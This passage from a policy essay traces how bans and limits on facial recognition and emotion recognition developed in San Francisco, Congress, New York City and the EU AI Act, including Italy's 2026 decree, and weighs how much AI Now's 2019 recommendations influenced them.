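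The *Post* found in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside forces for searches at least five times since the ban, though none produced a match. The risk was foreseeable, since Oakland's police department had told its council that agencies could reach a mugshot search run by the San Mateo County sheriff through a regional intelligence centre, and it wanted to keep that option, as Biometric Update reported before the vote. Oakland's council then barred the city from requesting searches or using information that anyone else obtained from one. In Berkeley, a council committee asked staff to analyse possible loopholes and the receipt of information from other agencies, according to the City of Berkeley (2019).

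Such wording is hard to enforce if no one outside the police knows of the request. San Francisco also weakened the penalty for violations. A draft amendment by Peskin, set out in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code*, allowed departments to acquire and keep the technology under certain conditions and blocked legal relief if the city corrected a violation promptly after notice. The board adopted it in 2019 as Ordinance 286-19. The first change, which covers phones, corrected an obvious overreach in the original text. The limit on lawsuits is harder to defend, because a department's promise to stop running forbidden searches does little for a person whose face it has already searched.

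Five known requests in five years are far fewer than the thousand searches that deputies in Washington County, Oregon, ran in a single year. The comparison is rough, since the *Post* could count only requests that appeared in records or that officials disclosed, but it suggests that San Francisco's ban reduced police searches without ending them.

A city ban like Somerville's stops the city's own police from scanning residents' faces, but it cannot bind federal agents. The privacy group EPIC (2026) reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used facial recognition over the past year to identify people and check their citizenship. ICE does not let people opt out, and it keeps the data for 15 years.

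### The federal moratorium bill

Federal legislation could close that gap. In June 2020, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley and Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Ayanna Pressley proposed the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. It would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and made some police grants conditional on similar state and local laws. Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) stresses that the act had no time limit. Its sponsors named it a moratorium, but their announcement of a later version, Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use* (2023), calls it a ban.

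AI Now's best claim to influence on federal legislation is Whittaker's testimony in January 2020. Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, another early supporter of the bill, both sat on the House oversight committee that heard her. But in July 2019 they had already proposed keeping facial recognition out of public housing, so they knew about the subject before she testified.

The federal bill's legal design most likely came from the Massachusetts campaign rather than from AI Now. The 2020 text would have lifted the prohibition only for uses that Congress authorised in a statute, and it listed what that statute had to contain. The list was nearly the same as the one in the 2019 Massachusetts bill, and Markey and Pressley both represent Massachusetts. AI Now's recommendation contained no such list, though its testimony may have strengthened support for a federal halt.

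Markey and his colleagues reintroduced the act on 25 September 2026. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that it covers identification by face, voice, gait and other lasting physical characteristics. It would bar federal money for such systems, keep unlawfully collected information out of court and let people sue. Only another act of Congress could lift the prohibition. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, describes this as a requirement for explicit congressional authorisation. In practice, this makes the moratorium hard to tell from a ban, which Congress could also repeal, although the bill's sponsors leave open the possibility of a law permitting some uses.

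The sponsors now emphasise immigration enforcement and the surveillance of protesters. They cite a mobile app that ICE and CBP officers use to identify people by their faces. In February, Markey, Jayapal, Merkley and Wyden proposed a narrower bill that would bar the two agencies from using biometric identification and require them to delete the data, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026). IANS lists the ACLU, EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the September bill's supporters. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

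### New York City's bills on private businesses

In New York City, the dispute has shifted from police use of facial recognition to its use by shops, arenas and landlords. Madison Square Garden has used it to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing the company. In one case, the system correctly identified a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop to Radio City Music Hall, and staff refused her entry because she worked for such a firm.

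A bill by Councilmember Shahana Hanif, Intro 0213, would stop businesses open to the public from using biometrics to identify or verify customers. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that the bill would also bar them from selling or sharing the data, and that customers could claim up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that a second bill, Intro 0428, would ban facial recognition in private residences. The tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers fought that use in 2019.

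Retailers say the technology helps them deal with repeat shoplifters, and the supermarket chain Fairway argues that theft raises prices for everyone. Hanif's bill would prevent this use, along with less troubling ones such as admitting ticket holders by face. Supporters of the bill point to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that the Federal Trade Commission banned from using facial recognition after its system repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters. They also fear that immigration authorities could obtain the data, though Hanif told reporters that this risk was still theoretical.

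By mid-August, 28 of the Council's 51 members had co-sponsored Hanif's bill, but Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani personally endorsed it in an interview with *Wired*, and the campaign group S.T.O.P. welcomed his endorsement on 5 November. A week later, the Council banned surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set different prices for different customers. S.T.O.P. responded by again calling for the ban on facial recognition, which the Council had still not passed.

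The bill would cover businesses and verification and let individuals sue, as AI Now demanded in 2019. The Illinois privacy law also lets individuals sue, but New York had already had a biometric law since 2021, with damages of up to $5,000 for selling customers' data, so its council did not need AI Now to learn about the Illinois law. The campaign's leaders include S.T.O.P., the New York Civil Liberties Union and Fight for the Future, whose director, Evan Greer, helped organise the August rally outside Madison Square Garden. Hacked files from the company included a three-page dossier on Greer.

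## Emotion recognition and remote identification in the EU AI Act

AI Now put emotion recognition at the top of its 2019 recommendations, but the American bans dealt mainly with identification. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, restricts both. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, and it bars police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions. The case for banning emotion recognition rests largely on a dispute in psychology over how much a face reveals about emotion.

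### What a face reveals

From the 1960s, the American psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere show a few basic emotions with the same facial movements. *From seeing to showing* gives the usual list as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Crawford (2021) describes how Ekman tested the idea in *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*, an essay adapted from *Atlas of AI*. He showed people in five countries, from Chile to Japan, photographs of posed expressions and asked them to choose the matching emotion from a list. In 1967 he took flash cards to the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had seen so little Western media that they were unlikely to have learned the answers from it. He struggled to work through translators, and that first attempt failed.

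A list of emotions to choose from hints at the expected answers. The historian Ruth Leys also found the method circular, because Ekman assumed that his photographs showed pure emotions, free of culture, and then used people's answers to prove that such emotions exist. Some of the image collections that developers used to train their software have the same problem, because they show people acting out Ekman's six emotions. A system trained on them can learn what people think anger looks like without learning how angry people behave.

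In a 2019 review of the research, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues concluded that nobody can "confidently infer happiness from a smile, anger from a scowl". Barrett accepts that software can detect a scowl, but inferring anger from it is unreliable, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the speaker is angry in 100 of 1,000 video clips. People scowl in 30 of the angry clips, and also in 90 of the other 900, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. Even software that detects scowls perfectly will label 120 clips as angry, of which only 30, or 25 per cent, are. It will also miss 70 of the 100 angry speakers.

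*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* tested that step with photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Across 13 categories of emotion, the actors showed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Viewers also judged the same face differently once they knew the scenario. The actors were posing, so the result is little direct evidence about spontaneous feeling, but one would expect actors to produce the standard expressions if anyone does.

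Other psychologists defend a version of Ekman's theory. *When You're Smiling* holds that each emotion has a typical expression, and that people's faces depart from it because of culture or because they suppress what they feel. This may well rescue the theory, but it does little to support emotion recognition software, since an employee who hides anger from a manager also hides it from the camera. Some emotions may have no distinctive expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives jealousy, envy and regret as examples. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, describe the scientific debate as unsettled and argue that people express emotion with the whole body, in context. The claim that software can tell what a particular person feels from the face alone has much weaker support than the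 theory of basic emotions.

In AI Now's 2018 report, Whittaker and colleagues compare affect recognition to physiognomy, the pseudoscience of reading character from facial features, which nineteenth-century scientists used to justify racism. The comparison fits software that claims to detect personality better than software that claims to detect a passing mood, because moods do affect facial expressions. Crawford cites more direct evidence of bias from a University of Maryland study, in which some software rated Black faces as angrier and more contemptuous than white faces, even after the study controlled for how much people were smiling.

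### If the software worked

Developers reply that the technology is young and could do good. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that experts see great potential in health care, cars and robotics if machines learn to interpret emotions reliably. Affectiva says it can make driving safer by monitoring the people in a car. Researchers can test that claim more easily than most, because they can count crashes. HireVue, whose interview software AI Now had criticised, stopped analysing applicants' faces in 2021 but continued to score their tone of voice. Ekman himself wrote to technology companies asking for evidence that their products worked and, according to Crawford, received no reply.

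A reliable system would answer the scientific objection, but Whittaker and colleagues also object to making someone else the judge of a person's "real" emotions. Their example is that psychiatrists in the 1960s diagnosed Black people with schizophrenia for supporting the civil rights movement. The example fits this objection poorly because those diagnoses were false, and an accurate system would not have made them. A better example is a manager whose software correctly shows which employees resent a pay cut. Partnership on AI's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* warns that automating the ability to read emotions would affect economic and political power. This is the argument from power again. It is strongest where people cannot easily refuse, as at work or in school, and much weaker for a car that warns a distracted driver and keeps no record.

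Crawford's own proposals in 2021 relied on the scientific objection. In April, she published a second comment in *Nature*, "Time to regulate AI that interprets human emotions". In *TIME* that August, she asked for scientific controls like those on medicines and vaccines. Such controls would have kept most emotion recognition off the market, because sellers would have to prove that it works, but they would not stop a manager from using software that passed the test.

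### From a dropped moratorium to a partial ban

In January 2020 the press obtained a draft of a European Commission white paper on AI, which raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public spaces for three to five years while experts worked out how to assess and manage the risks. AI Now had demanded a similar halt the month before, but without a time limit. Even in the draft, however, the Commission preferred to rely on existing data protection law, and when it published the white paper in February, it promised a public debate instead of a ban.

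Existing law was stricter for companies than for police. Almeida, Shmarko and Lomas (2021), in *The ethics of facial recognition technologies, surveillance, and accountability*, explain that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids using biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or another exemption applies. The regulation left member states to set their own exemptions for law enforcement, so the rules for police differed between countries.

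The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft restricted live identification by police but did not ban emotion recognition, face databases or biometric categorisation, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). That June, the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, used their Joint Opinion 5/2021 to ask for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, whether by face, gait or voice. They also asked for a ban on inferring emotions, with narrow exceptions such as health. The European Parliament took up much of this in June 2023. Several member states wanted more freedom for their police, according to Magenta (2026) in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*. Parliament and the member states compromised that December.

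| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with exceptions |
| Searches of recorded footage | High-risk | Banned, except for serious crimes with a court's permission | High-risk, with extra conditions |
| Emotion recognition | Mostly allowed | Banned in policing, border control, work and education | Banned at work and in education |
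| Untargeted scraping of faces | Not banned | Banned | Banned |
| Categorisation by sensitive traits | Not banned | Banned | Banned, with an exception for police data |

"High-risk" is the Act's label for systems that people may use if they meet requirements such as testing, documentation and human oversight.

### What Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the Act lists the banned practices, and four of its clauses concern biometrics.

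**Scraping.** Nobody may use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a tool that gathers several billion faces from social media, a description that fits Clearview AI's database.

**Emotions.** Employers, schools and universities may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This would rule out a system the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota considered, which read students' emotions through a webcam and gave the teacher a summary. The Commission's guidelines count recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban also covers job interviews. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the ban does not cover software that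 infers emotions from written text. It also does not cover software that detects physical states such as pain or a pilot's fatigue.

The Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. For instance, a social media platform is not allowed to guess users' sexual orientation from their photos to choose advertisements. Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired images remains legal, and police may categorise biometric data in some cases.

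**Live identification.** Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

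A court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police may start at once, but they must apply within 24 hours and delete everything if the request is refused. A member state must also pass its own law to allow live use, and it may set stricter rules or adopt none of the exceptions.

The draft defined "real-time" identification as identification "without a significant delay", although Crawford complained in *TIME* that it did not define the term. Neither the draft nor the final Act gives a number of minutes or hours. Crawford's more serious point, which came from the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Borgesius, was that a camera system that recognised faces during a protest would be illegal, while police could lawfully run the same software on the footage afterwards.

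### A call centre, a police interview and a protest

A call centre may not use voice analysis to track whether its employees are angry. It may use the same software on its customers, as CMS notes, although it has to tell them. The company could then rank its employees by how often their callers get angry. This would put much of the same pressure on employees, but the ban probably does not cover it because the software would not be inferring their emotions.

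The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, so police may use software that claims to detect fear or deception in the suspects they interview. The Act treats such systems as high-risk, but it exempts lawful criminal investigations from the duty to inform people that the systems are being used on them. This is hard to reconcile with the science, because innocent people are frightened in police interviews too. Crawford describes how the same problem affected SPOT, an American airport programme that used 94 supposed signs of stress, fear or deception. It cost $900 million without any evidence of clear success. The European Parliament's version of the Act would have banned police from using emotion recognition.

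If a city camera records someone throwing a bottle at a march, police may search for that face in their database the next day. They do not need a court's approval for a first identification based on verifiable facts. They may not run every face in the crowd to find out who attended, because the Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. The final text is therefore better than the draft Crawford criticised, but governments can weaken this limit by changing what counts as an offence. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine those who attended. It is debatable whether such a petty offence is enough to justify a search under the Act.

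### Agreement with AI Now, and influence

AI Now wanted to ban affect recognition in four kinds of decision, and the Act covers two of them, hiring and the assessment of pupils. It does not ban insurers from reading customers' emotions, and it does not count pain as an emotion. Its restrictions on identification are narrower than AI Now's proposed halt, because the ban on live identification applies only to police. A shop that scans its customers has to comply with the GDPR and the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act also leaves verification largely unregulated and gives communities no right to refuse a system. It goes further than AI Now did in one respect, since its bans have no built-in end.

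In recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lawmakers justify the emotion recognition ban by citing the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems, and the way emotional expression varies across cultures and situations. Barrett and colleagues' 2019 review identified the same three shortcomings in nearly the same words. The drafters very likely took them from the review, or from someone who had quoted it. AI Now and Crawford also relied on Barrett, so we can't tell from the recital whether the drafters had read them.

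The timing does not suggest that AI Now influenced the Act either. AI Now called for the ban sixteen months before the Commission published a proposal without one. The wider bans came after the data protection bodies had asked for them, and *Prohibited AI Practices* credits campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. By the test applied to the American laws, the overlap with AI Now's position is evidence of agreement but does not show influence.

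### The rules in late 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission published its guidelines on them two days later, according to Freshfields, a law firm. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides how far regulators may fine public authorities, so fines may do little to deter the police, whom the live identification clause is meant to restrain.

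In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the digital omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it added two bans and repealed nothing already in force, but delayed the requirements for many high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. The delay covers biometric systems. Until then, the Act's conditions on searching recorded footage do not apply, nor do most of its requirements for emotion recognition by police or on customers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, still restrict these uses. AI Now argued against letting such uses continue while rules are pending, but the EU has done so for those it chose to regulate rather than ban.

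In 2021 Italy's data protection authority blocked a live facial recognition system that the police wanted, because it lacked an adequate legal basis. Biometric Update's *Real-time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority* reports that the authority asked for rules on who could go on a watchlist, on false matches and on bias against ethnic minorities. Biometric Update's *Italy to limit face biometrics systems use nationwide to police* reports that the authority later told two municipalities to stop their experiments until legislation was in place, or at least until the end of 2023. This was close to the halt until regulation that Crawford called for in the title of her 2019 comment, but it had an exception for criminal investigations, and police kept using facial recognition on recorded images.

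The regulation that followed permits live use. On 4 August 2026 the Italian cabinet approved a decree that lets police use live recognition to prevent specific threats and to find missing people and victims of certain crimes. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* reports that a public prosecutor can authorise it for 15 days, extendable by another 15, and must specify the area and the people sought. Police must delete data they collect without authorisation, unless they obtained it lawfully "on another legal basis". The data protection authority had warned that this exception was too vague, but the cabinet did not specify which cases it covers.

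A separate article of the draft, which caused more alarm, would let authorities store the biometric data of everyone passing through places such as squares and stadiums for seven days, in case they need to search it after a crime. The government argues that collecting data and recognising people are separate stages, and that recognition would happen only after a crime. This argument may keep the scheme outside the ban on live identification, but it is weaker against the ban on scraping, which forbids building face databases indiscriminately from camera footage, regardless of when they are searched. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, said the decree risked mass collection of biometric data, and a Commission spokesperson stressed that the Act prohibits using AI to monitor people's daily movements.

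The cabinet kept the seven-day limit but added a check by a judge and ruled out permanent biometric archives, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). McConvey reported on 1 October in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) that live use had begun.
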